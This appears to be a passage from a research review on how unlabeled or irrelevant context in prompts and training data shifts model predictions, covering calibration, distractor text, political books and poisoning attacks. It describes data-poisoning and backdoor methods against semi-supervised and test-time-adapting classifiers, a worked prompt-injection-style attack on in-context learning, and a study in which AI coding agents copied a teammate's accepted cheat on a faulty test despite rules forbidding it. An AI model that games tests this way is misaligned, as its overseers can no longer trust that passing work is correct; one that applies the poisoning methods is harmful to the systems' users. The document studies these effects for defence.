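An input's vocabulary alone can also favor an answer. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J random words in place of a message and asked whether the message was hateful or neutral. With random English words, the model favored neither answer. With random words from the hate-speech data set, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, even though that data set has nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral messages.

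They call this domain-label bias and measure it as half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{bias}=\frac12\sum_y \big|p(y\mid \text{random English words})-p(y\mid \text{random words from the task})\big|$$

In this example the bias is about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. On data sets with a large bias, GPT-J rarely did better than guessing. Using larger versions of GPT-3 or adding more labeled examples did not solve the problem.

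The experiment used random words as the query, so it shows that the words in an input can change the model's prediction for that input. It doesn't show that words in neighboring unlabeled inputs would have the same effect. Testing that would require keeping the query fixed and varying the neighboring inputs.

Label bias persists in newer models. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models eight labeled examples that alternated between two labels. Llama-3 collapsed toward one label on 13 of 18 usable label pairs, and Qwen3.5 on 7 of 20. These prompts contained labels, so the result is related to the finding about random words but does not replicate it.

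### Calibration and the search for neutral text

Calibration tries to remove such a bias by measuring the model's preference on text that should favor no answer. Fei and colleagues average the model's probabilities over 20 random texts made of words from the task, then divide each prediction by that average. If the random texts give "hate" 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, and a real message gets 0.90 and 0.10, the corrected scores are

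$$\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx 0.95 \quad\text{for "hate"},\qquad \frac{0.10}{0.05}=2 \quad\text{for "neutral"}$$

The correction changes the decision to "neutral" because the score of 0.90 for "hate" is lower than the model's usual preference for that label on this vocabulary. On three sets of tweets, the correction raised GPT-3's average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 47.4 to 61.8. An older correction that used "N/A" as the neutral text reached 49.8.

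The placeholder "N/A" is not a neutral input. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examined a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both fields contain "N/A", they match, and the model is more likely to predict "yes". Random words can cause a similar problem if the model picks up accidental connections between the two fields. In both cases, calibration treats the model's response to the placeholder as a general bias and adjusts real predictions by the wrong amount.

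Zhou and colleagues avoid placeholders by using the real test inputs. The model scores each input in a separate prompt, and a program averages the probabilities over the batch:

$$\hat p(y)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x_i,C)$$

Here C is the instruction and any labeled examples. The program then divides each prediction by this average, as before. Across more than ten language and image tasks, the method did better overall than earlier calibration methods.

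The correction also makes an item's answer depend on the other items in its batch. Suppose a customer's message scores 0.70 for "billing" and 0.30 for "technical fault". If the batch averages 0.5 for each, the answer stays "billing", but if it averages 0.8 and 0.2, dividing by the averages gives 0.875 and 1.5, and the answer becomes "technical fault". If 80% of the messages in that second batch are in fact about billing, the averages match the true proportions and the correction removes useful information.

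This is not steering by context as defined earlier, because no other message enters the prompt. But an evaluator who sees only the final answers could easily mistake it for steering, so they would need to check whether the system calibrates its scores.

### Context that rearranges representations

Unlabeled material can also change a model's internal state without obviously changing its answers. *ICLR*, which used lists of words from a hidden grid or ring, averaged Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors for each word over the last 50 words of the list and compared these averages as the list grew.

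With enough context, the arrangement of the vectors came to match the hidden shape. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides. Their vectors were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26. The Dirichlet energy measures this change by adding up the squared distances between the vectors of words that are neighbors on the grid or ring. Spectral clustering keeps the same kind of sum small. The energy fell while the words remained distinct, so the model had not reached the trivial solution of giving every word the same vector.

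The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. The researchers checked whether the model might simply be copying a word's neighbors from earlier in the list. If each word is drawn at random from n possibilities, the chance that a given word has already appeared among l words is

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For a ring of 50 words, this kind of copying would give 64% accuracy after 50 words. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly and then quickly, so this kind of copying doesn't explain it.

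When the words were the days of the week in a scrambled order, the two directions along which the vectors varied most still showed the normal weekly cycle, and a ring in the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth directions. Given enough context, the model still learned to continue the scrambled sequence.

When a model continues a sequence, each earlier step serves as a solved example, so a strict test of unlabeled context would present the list first and then ask about something in it other than the next word. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* comes closer to this. It compared lists at the start of the model's own response, which the model continued, with lists in the user's prompt. The new representations formed about equally well in both conditions, but models reliably named a valid next word only when continuing their own response. Evaluators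 therefore can't conclude that unlabeled context will change a model's decisions just because it has rearranged the model's representations.

### Cueing a skill or supplying information

When unlabeled inputs help, they may cue a skill the model already has, much as a student who sees a page of equations knows to do algebra. Or they may supply information about the task, such as which input features occur together.

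Lampinen and colleagues think unlabeled inputs can cue a model to do common tasks, such as math problem sheets, and expect answers to be necessary only when a task is truly new. But they allow that unlabeled inputs might help even with a new task if training has narrowed down the plausible rules enough.

Most results with language models are consistent with cueing. Qwen's own solutions helped it as much as correct ones did, and random labels often preserved much of the benefit of examples. The shuffled-column experiment by Kobialka and colleagues did show a model using relations among unlabeled inputs, but they had trained that model on tables for this purpose.

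Testing whether context gives a model new information requires a task the model can't already know. Kossen and colleagues built one from private messages between two of the paper's authors, in which the model had to identify who wrote each message. LLaMA-2 models learned to do this better than chance from labeled examples. The test could be extended by adding unlabeled messages by the same two people or, in a control condition, unlabeled messages by two other people. If both additions helped equally, the benefit would come from cueing the model's general skill at recognizing authors.

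In a stricter version, the two explanations would predict opposite answers. For example, an invented plant could have two types. The prompt labels a plant with round leaves and red roots "type A" and one with pointed leaves and blue roots "type B". The query plant has round leaves and blue roots, so the labeled examples don't determine its type.

The experimenter then adds one of two sets of unlabeled plants, which also have white or yellow flowers and either a sweet smell or none. In the "leaf" set, round leaves always come with white flowers and a sweet smell, and root color varies at random. In the "root" set, red roots always come with white flowers and a sweet smell, and leaf shape varies at random. Every word appears equally often in both sets. A third set contains the same words with all the features shuffled.

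| Unlabeled plants | Prediction if they only cue a skill | Prediction if they supply information |
|---|---|---|
| "Leaf" set | Same shift as the other sets, or none | Toward type A |
| "Root" set | Same shift as the other sets, or none | Toward type B |
| Shuffled set | Same shift as the other sets, or none | No consistent shift |

The model should answer at once with a single letter, so it can't write pseudo-labels for the other plants first. The experimenter should also swap the roles of the words across many prompts, in case the model already associates round leaves with "A". A difference between the first two sets would then have to come from how the features occur together.

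Queries with clear answers would test cueing separately. If unlabeled descriptions of invented stones improved accuracy on queries about plants as much as unlabeled descriptions of plants did, the model would be benefiting from recognizing the type of exercise. Both effects could occur together, and their sizes could differ between a model trained only to continue text and one also trained to follow instructions.

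## Experiments with documents, histories and other questions in the prompt

Everyday prompts rarely include lists of unanswered inputs. An assistant's context more often contains web pages, a long report, earlier turns of a conversation or several questions at once. Experiments with such text, which contains no instructions, have used material ranging from strings of random letters to records of which answers passed a check. The effects tend to be larger when the material contains more information about the answer, but those experiments are also the least informative about unlabeled data.

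### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Shi and others (2023) showed that irrelevant information could substantially degrade language models' arithmetic reasoning. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) report that the average accuracy of recent models is much steadier. They placed 10,000 tokens of words made of random letters before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

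These averages hide changes in both directions. If $s_{i0}$ is the probability that the model answers question i correctly without added text, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with text j, then the average change for that question and the instability over all N questions are

$$\Delta_i=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0},\qquad \text{instability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Suppose a model's chance of answering one question correctly falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while its chance on another rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Average accuracy stays at 0.6, but the instability is 0.4.

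The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points. The last column is the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

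A model that samples its answers will vary even when the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it. They then estimated how much instability would appear if both sets of answers had been sampled without added text, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw figure was 4.6 points, of which 2.2 were noise, leaving an effect of 2.4 points.

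Accuracy changed on different questions for each model, and the average correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. A model's uncertainty about a question helped predict how much its accuracy would change, but not the direction. Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to produce a measurable effect. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

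Random letters carry no information about the task, so a Bayesian learner would ignore them, and the changes they cause in a model's decisions are malfunctions. Because meaningless text can change decisions, an experimenter who wants to show that a document's content steers a model has to compare the document with meaningless text of the same length, not just with an empty prompt.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that irrelevant text does harm partly because models check their work less. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, marked as "old data", in front of 400 olympiad-level math problems. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank by half, from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell less, from 82.8% to 80.3%. Replacing the Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs made little difference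 to the two models tested that way.

On easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner with the plays in the prompt, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. To test whether the plays directly caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model continue it under different prompts. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so the text in the prompt caused the difference.

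The model's written reasoning would not have revealed this, because it rarely mentioned the plays and, when it did, only dismissed them as irrelevant. In one case, the reasoning included a brief check of whether a math problem came from *Coriolanus*. Further training on prompts with irrelevant text brought a smaller model's reasoning back to nearly its normal length, but the model's accuracy was still 2.3 points lower with the plays in the prompt than without them.

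Distractors that resemble relevant material can reduce performance more than other distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that these "hard negatives" caused the largest losses for most models, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance fell by 38.3% in one noisy condition. But a document that looks relevant may also suggest an answer, so a larger drop does not mean that the model is more sensitive to irrelevant text.

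### Other questions in the same prompt

Zhang and colleagues also tried web pages, random tokens and conversation histories in which the model had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The histories caused the most instability on both benchmarks the researchers compared, probably because they look most like the task. The other questions are not strictly unlabeled, because the histories include the model's answers to them.

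Rodionov and colleagues gave each model two independent math problems in one prompt and told it to solve them separately. Each problem appeared once first and once second. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on problems presented alone, and how many percentage points it lost when a problem shared a prompt with another.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Loss in first place | Loss in second place |
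|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

When the model starts on the first problem, the second is an unlabeled input in the strict sense, and accuracy on the first fell by 7 to 15 points. But the model also had to solve the second problem, spent fewer tokens on each, and may have worked on both before writing either answer. An experimenter could separate the effect of the second problem's presence from the effect of having to solve it by leaving it in the prompt and asking the model to solve only the first.

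Larger batches have the same ambiguity. The other questions can affect an answer because they are in the prompt, because the model has already answered some of them, or because the model reasons less about each question. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that models reason much more briefly about a question in a batch than about the same question alone. That can be an advantage on easy questions, where long reasoning mainly uses more tokens. Any of these three mechanisms could have caused the shifts in grading that Xie and Alanwar measured when they changed a batch.

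Survey researchers sometimes want one answer to influence another. *SCBO* (2026) has a model predict how a person would answer many survey questions. Because a person's answers are usually correlated, it puts related questions in one prompt so that later predictions can draw on earlier ones. This correlation is the link between inputs and answers that Seeger's condition requires, although the information passes through pseudo-labels. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for such surveys, offers three formats: each question in a new conversation, all questions in one conversation, or all in a single prompt. Two surveys with identical wording may therefore give different results if their formats differ.

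A batch can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request, as *Safety in Batches?* (2026) found.

A useful test would list all the questions first and have the model answer them in order, without reasoning beforehand. Its first answer could then depend on the other questions but not on its answers to them. If the first question were moved to the end, the model's answer to it could also depend on those other answers and on the question's new position.

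### Books that argue for a position

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of documents with a clear point of view. They asked six models to support or oppose 51 political proposals, such as stricter gun control or a ban on single-use plastics. The model then read one of 14 texts, half conservative-leaning and half progressive-leaning, and answered the questions again. The texts included Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and Karl Marx's *Capital*, and the researchers cut them off at 80,000 words.

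In the reading arm, the prompt contained the whole text, and the model had to summarize the parts that captured the text's spirit. In the research arm, the model searched the web for material about the text and summarized what it found. The model was not told in either arm what to think of the proposals.

The researchers also measured which actions the model chose. In one scenario, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an applicant whose documents were missing. Another model then judged which political position the choice implied. This measure is indirect, since someone could deny the applicant just to follow the rules, without wanting stricter immigration controls.

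The table gives the percentage of stated views and of tool choices that changed.

| Model | Views, reading | Views, research | Tool choices, reading | Tool choices, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
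| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

Grok 4's 27.2% is about 14 of the 51 answers. GPT-5's figures for the individual texts average 10.4%, below the 13.5% in the table. Geng and colleagues suggest that research had less effect because the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

The experiment has no condition in which the researchers asked the questions again without the text. Its significance tests compare the share of changed answers with zero, but that share can't be negative, so any random variation pushes it above zero. The percentages therefore mix the effect of the text with the model's ordinary inconsistency.

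The results for individual texts allow a rough estimate of how much of the change is inconsistency. In the research arm, GPT-5 changed no stated views for five of the 14 texts, so its answers must be very stable when the questions are repeated. Its changes after reading, which reached 31.4% for *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, are therefore almost entirely caused by what was in the prompt. Grok 4 is harder to judge because it changed at least 7.8% of its views for 12 of the 14 research topics. Even if all the change in its research arm were noise, its reading arm would still show 16 points more change. For Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, the difference between the two arms is only one to four points.

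Differences between books are also evidence that the effect is real. Grok 4 changed 51.0% of its views after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and 13.7% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*, a gap that repeating the questions could hardly produce. Views generally moved toward the text's position. Conservative texts changed more answers, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had more room to move toward conservative views.

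Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement ratings from 0 to 100. After Scruton's book, Grok 4's ratings moved an average of 54 points away from its original position, far too much to come from answers that were nearly balanced to begin with. After the seven progressive texts, it changed about 20% of its yes-or-no answers, but its ratings moved by an average of close to zero. That average counts movement away from the original view as positive and movement toward it as negative, so real shifts may have canceled out, or the changes may have been random.

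The tool choices are weaker evidence. Gemini changed between 23% and 33% of them whichever text it read, and it changed nearly as many after research. Much of this change may come from inconsistency in Gemini's choices or in the other model's judgments.

These books are testimony, like the editorial about closing a city center to cars, so giving them some weight is not necessarily a malfunction. To test whether the directly relevant passages caused the shift, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences closest in meaning to each of ten political topics. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on these topics both when it saw the full text and when the 200 closest sentences were removed. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 77–90% of its answers when it saw only the closest sentences, so either part of the text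 was enough to change most answers. A long book repeats its outlook in many places, and its general vocabulary might also favor one answer, as words typical of hate speech did for GPT-J.

The experiment shows that reading a book can change a model's stated views, but without further controls it doesn't show which property of the text is responsible. Testing an unrelated book of the same length would show how much of the shift comes from reading any long text, and testing a book that covers the same subjects without taking sides would help separate out the effect of the original book's arguments.

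### A teammate's accepted cheat

Some prompts contain an answer to the problem the model has to solve. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that one or two incorrect drafts in the prompt consistently lowered the accuracy of reasoning models. Such drafts act as mislabeled examples.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a case where the prompt also shows how someone judged the answer. AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade them to write code tailored to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, which labeled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

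Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then removed parts of the record, including a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat, the verdict "accepted" and the sentence | 81 of 84 |
| A cheat and the sentence | 74 of 84 |
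| A cheat and the verdict | 68 of 84 |
| A cheat only (from a separate experiment) | 54 of 84 |
| The sentence only, working alone | 30 of 68 |
| An empty record, without the sentence | 4 of 68 |

The verdict works as a label because it pairs a submission with the system's result. Correct programs always fail the faulty test, so the record shows them as rejected and the cheat as accepted. From these pairs, an agent can learn what the checker accepts, even though the rule in the instructions is different. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, so its influence was often visible. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

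Vaid calls the record "unlabeled" when it shows no verdicts. In this report's terms, it still contains a label, because a teammate's program is an answer to the same problem. This explains why most agents copied the cheat when the record showed no verdict, and even when it marked the cheat as rejected. The cheat showed them a method that worked, and an accepting verdict suggested that the method was allowed.

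The sentence about acceptance is closer to text without instructions. It states a fact about the checker and shows no solution, yet 44% of the agents that saw it cheated. The comparison isn't perfect because those agents worked alone, while the agents with an empty record belonged to a team.

Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, without verdicts, and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

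Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the context included an accepted cheat.

### Numbers that change the choice of animal

A prompt can also influence an answer by mentioning something that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told a model that it loved a certain number and thought about it all the time, then asked for its favorite animal. The number slightly changed the probabilities of the animals, although nothing in the prompt linked the two.

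Velmurugan tested whether the link between animals and numbers works in both directions. Some prompts said the model loved an animal, and others said it loved a number. For each of 18 animals, Velmurugan compared how likely each number was after the animal's prompt with how likely the animal was after that number's prompt. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 for the 70B version. Two small Qwen models showed no positive correlation.

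A second test showed that the number affects the answer. Velmurugan ran the model on two prompts with different numbers and copied the internal vector at the answer position from the first run into the second. In the 70B model, copying the vector halfway through the layers made the animal probabilities mostly follow the number in the first prompt. In the 8B model, copying it at that depth had almost no effect.

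This is a boundary case because the prompt instructs the model to fill its answers with its love for the number. The instruction doesn't mention animals, so it doesn't dictate the answer, but it does tell the model to let the number affect what it writes. The experiment can't show whether a number that merely appears in a document would have the same effect.

### How close each experiment comes to unlabeled context

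The ranking below starts with the material closest to an unlabeled input. Velmurugan's prompts fall outside it because of their instruction.

| Material | What it reveals about the answer | What the design cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A second math problem (Rodionov and colleagues) | Nothing direct; it is an unsolved problem of the same kind | Whether the problem's presence or the extra work lowers accuracy |
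| Random letters (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing | Whether models learn from unlabeled inputs, since there is nothing to learn |
| Shakespeare's plays (Rodionov and colleagues) | Nothing relevant | Whether documents in ordinary use have the same effect |
| Other questions with the model's answers (Zhang and colleagues) | The format, and answers to similar questions | Whether the questions or the answers matter |
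| Political books (Geng and colleagues) | Arguments for one side | How much comes from the arguments, from length or from asking twice |
| Teammates' programs (Vaid) | A complete answer, often with a verdict | Whether context without answers would spread cheating |

Random letters rank below a second math problem because an unlabeled input has to be of the same kind as the query, not because they contain less information. None of these experiments changed only how the unlabeled items group together while keeping the words and the amount of work constant, so they can't show whether a language model uses such groupings the way semi-supervised learning describes.

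## Attack experiments: can unlabeled material force a wrong answer?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the extra material for its topic or length, or at random, and usually averaged the effect over many questions. An attacker would instead look for the material most likely to make the model answer a particular question wrong, so a small average effect doesn't show that a system is safe.

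The attacker considered here can add material to what a learner reads but can't supply answers or instructions, or change the query, the labeled examples or the model's original weights. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to get a particular wrong answer to one particular query, while in an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to cause more errors of any kind. Success also depends on what the attacker knows, such as the query, the other inputs or the weights.

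Many people are in this position, since anyone can send a company a message, upload a photograph or write a product page. Unlabeled data also gets less checking than labeled data, because its advantage is that nobody has to go through it item by item.

### A chain of unlabeled images

The clearest demonstration that unlabeled material can force a wrong answer involves training rather than prompts. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) attacked image classifiers that train on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones, using their own predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabeled images.

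The number line used earlier already contains a small version of the attack. Uncolored points at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 carried the color black from the labeled point at 0 to the query at 6. Carlini did the same with pictures. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call a certain photograph of a dog, x\*, a bird. The attacker takes a photograph x′ that the victim has correctly labeled "bird" and blends the two, pixel by pixel:

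$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^{*}$$

The blend is the bird at α = 0 and the dog at α = 1, and values in between gradually change one into the other. The attacker adds the whole series to the unlabeled data. Early in training, the classifier learns that the starting image, x′, is a bird. It then gives the same label to the nearest blend, trains on that label, and repeats the process with the next blend. In one run, the classifier recognized the starting image after about ten rounds of training, and the wrong label reached the target at round 80.

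No image in the chain has a false label. A single unlabeled image near the boundary isn't enough, because the classifier labels it correctly. In the best chains, images were about three times as dense near the starting image as near the target. One alternative spacing, which left too few images near the target, failed in all eight attempts at the smallest budget because the label typically stopped spreading at about α = 0.9.

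Carlini tested three recent training methods on three image collections, with eight attacks for each combination. When the poisoned images made up 0.1% of the unlabeled data, 67% of the attacks produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen. At 0.5%, 91% did. In CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, 0.1% is about 50 images. The classifiers' accuracy on other images stayed the same, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

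The attacker in these tests knew one of the labeled images. Without that knowledge, attacks with 1% of the data always made the classifier mislabel the target, but only about half produced the label the attacker wanted.

More accurate methods were more vulnerable. With 250 labeled images and 0.2% poison, attacks on the three best methods succeeded over 80% of the time, while attacks on four older methods with around 60% accuracy rarely worked. To check that this wasn't due to differences between old and new designs, Carlini trained the three best methods for less time and with a smaller network. Both their accuracy and their vulnerability fell. Carlini attributes this to better methods getting more information out of the unlabeled data. If so, the same use of unlabeled data that improves accuracy also makes these methods vulnerable, and a learner that ignores unlabeled inputs would be immune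 to this attack.

Extra labels protected some methods. On CIFAR-10, five of eight attacks on MixMatch succeeded with 40 labels, but only one of eight did with 4,000. Seven of eight attacks on FixMatch, the most accurate method, succeeded with either number of labels.

Carlini also tested two defenses. One groups images with similar pixel values and discards the largest group, which contains the chain. This stopped the basic attack, but an attacker could avoid it by shifting the colors or positions of the images. The other tracks how each image's predicted label changes during training. A normal image's prediction depends on many other images, whereas the prediction for an image in the chain closely follows those of its neighbors from one round to the next. This pattern perfectly separated poisoned images from clean ones in every successful attack, but the defense requires training the classifier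 twice. It doesn't carry over directly to a prompt, because a transformer processes its prompt without any training rounds to track.

Later work extended the attack to backdoors, in which every input that carries a chosen mark, or trigger, gets the wrong label. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) describes one that poisoned only unlabeled examples, at a rate of 0.2%, and succeeded 97% of the time. According to *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023), marked images work much better if they come from the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The learner tries to label every unlabeled image correctly, so marked images from other classes teach it to associate the trigger with those classes instead. Defenses have followed, including *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), which assumes an attacker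 who can poison the unlabeled data but not the labels or the model.

### Attacks through a shared test batch

A prompt affects a model when it answers rather than during training. The closest established parallel in image recognition is test-time adaptation, in which a trained classifier adjusts to the unlabeled images it is about to classify. This helps when, for example, a camera starts producing foggy pictures, but it also lets one person's image affect the label given to another's.

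Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, exploited this connection, in another result that later work has since qualified. Their main route was batch normalization, a step that rescales each internal feature by its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch:

$$z' = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a feature averages 1 over a batch of 200 images and has the value 2 for the target image, so the target is above average. The attacker replaces ten other images whose value is 1 with images whose value is 41. The batch average rises to (190 × 1 + 10 × 41)/200 = 3, and the unchanged target is now below average. A real network has thousands of such features, and the attacker has to find images that shift them in a useful combination.

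Wu and colleagues found such images by gradient descent. For each attack, they picked one image in a batch of 200 and a random wrong label for it. The table gives the range of success rates across six adaptation methods. The three collections are photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage.

| Collection | 5 malicious images | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | not reported | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
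| CIFAR-100-C | not reported | 26–47% | 72–94% | about 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 58–81% | 93–99% | 100% | not reported |

These figures assume an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current weights and can see every other image in the batch. In the main experiments, the malicious images could also look like anything. When Wu and colleagues allowed only almost invisible changes, the attack on ImageNet-C needed 32 images to succeed nearly every time.

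One of their defenses mixes the batch average with the average from training, which the attacker can't change. If the training average in the example is 1 and gets 60% of the weight, the combined average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and the target at 2 is above average again. With this weight and a model trained to resist manipulated images, attacks with 20 malicious images succeeded only about 20% of the time, though attacks with more images could still work. Processing every image separately removes the problem, but Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually adapt less well.

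Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that these assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows the original model but can't see its current weights or other users' images. They adapted the attack by Wu and colleagues to these limits, with the aim of causing errors in general, and it raised the average error of seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C only from 18.3% to 20.1%. New attacks designed for this harder setting raised the average to about 36%, but the effect varied widely between methods. One of them raised the error of TENT, a simple method, from 20% to 74%, but that of CoTTA only from 16.5% to 17.5%. Practices that made models more robust included ignoring low-confidence predictions and averaging the weights over time.

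These error rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier success rates, since forcing one chosen answer is a different goal from causing errors everywhere. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) came closer to the original goal without access to other users' images. About 90% of the inputs that carried the attack's trigger received the chosen label, while the overall distribution of predictions stayed nearly normal. But the trigger has to appear in the victim's input, which breaks the rule that the attacker can't alter the query.

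*FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which attacks models that several users adapt jointly, confirms that poisoning does less damage without access to the live model, though it still works. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that the models always recovered after its attacks. Recovery is simpler with a prompt, because removing the material from the prompt ends its influence on later answers.

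### The same idea inside a prompt

Transformers normally rescale each position separately, so inputs can affect one another only through attention, not through a batch average. The two-layer example of label propagation shows how an attacker could use attention. Its prompt had one labeled example, a positive point at (0.6, 0.8), and the query (0.5, −0.6). With four unlabeled points, two at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0), the query scored 0.84, so the answer was "positive".

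Now an attacker adds two more unlabeled points, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first layer gives them the provisional labels 0.8 and −0.8, because that is how similar they are to the labeled example. The class direction changes from (3.6, 1.6) to (3.6, 3.2), and the query's score becomes

$$0.5\times 3.6-0.6\times 3.2=-0.12$$

The answer is now "negative", even though the labeled example, the query and the other unlabeled points have not changed. This illustrates the arithmetic and is not an experiment on a trained model.

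The arithmetic also shows how the attacker would choose the points. In this two-layer rule, with c = 1, an extra unlabeled point u changes the score of a query x by

$$(x\cdot u)\,(u\cdot s),\qquad s=\sum_i y_i\,x_i$$

where s is the sum of the labeled inputs, each multiplied by its label. The first factor measures how similar the new point is to the query, and the second how similar it is to the labeled examples. To lower the score, the attacker needs a point that resembles one and is opposed to the other. Such a point exists unless x and s lie in exactly the same direction.

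| Points the attacker adds | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| One at (0, 1) | −0.48 | 0.36 |
| One at (0, 1), one at (0, −1) | −0.96 | −0.12 |
| One at (0, 2) | −1.92 | −1.08 |

Doubling a point's distance from the origin quadruples its effect, so a single distant point can outweigh many ordinary ones. With 40 honest unlabeled points instead of four, in the same two places, the score would be 11.64. The attacker would then need 13 pairs like the one above, or just one pair at (0, 3.5) and (0, −3.5), which would bring the score down to −0.12. Adding more honest data is therefore poor protection unless something limits how far a point can lie from the origin.

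Text gives an attacker less freedom. A language model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and its layers rescale their vectors, so an attacker can't write a message whose vector is arbitrarily far away. The attacker would probably need more messages instead, and would also need to know roughly how the model represents the query and the labeled examples. A model with a single optimal attention layer would be immune because it ignores unlabeled inputs.

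### Attacks that also supply labels

Published attacks on in-context learners let the attacker change more than unlabeled material. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that learn linear regression, where each label is a number computed from the input by a hidden linear rule. It proves that replacing one labeled example can make a trained single-layer linear transformer output any number the attacker wants.

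The proof covers two cases: the attacker either chooses the label for an ordinary-looking input or chooses the input for a given label. In the second case the attacker controls only the input, but the label must not be zero. The model's prediction depends on the sum of each input multiplied by its label, so an input with label 0 contributes nothing, whatever its value. If 0 stands for a missing label, as in the proofs about label propagation, the theorem doesn't apply to unlabeled inputs.

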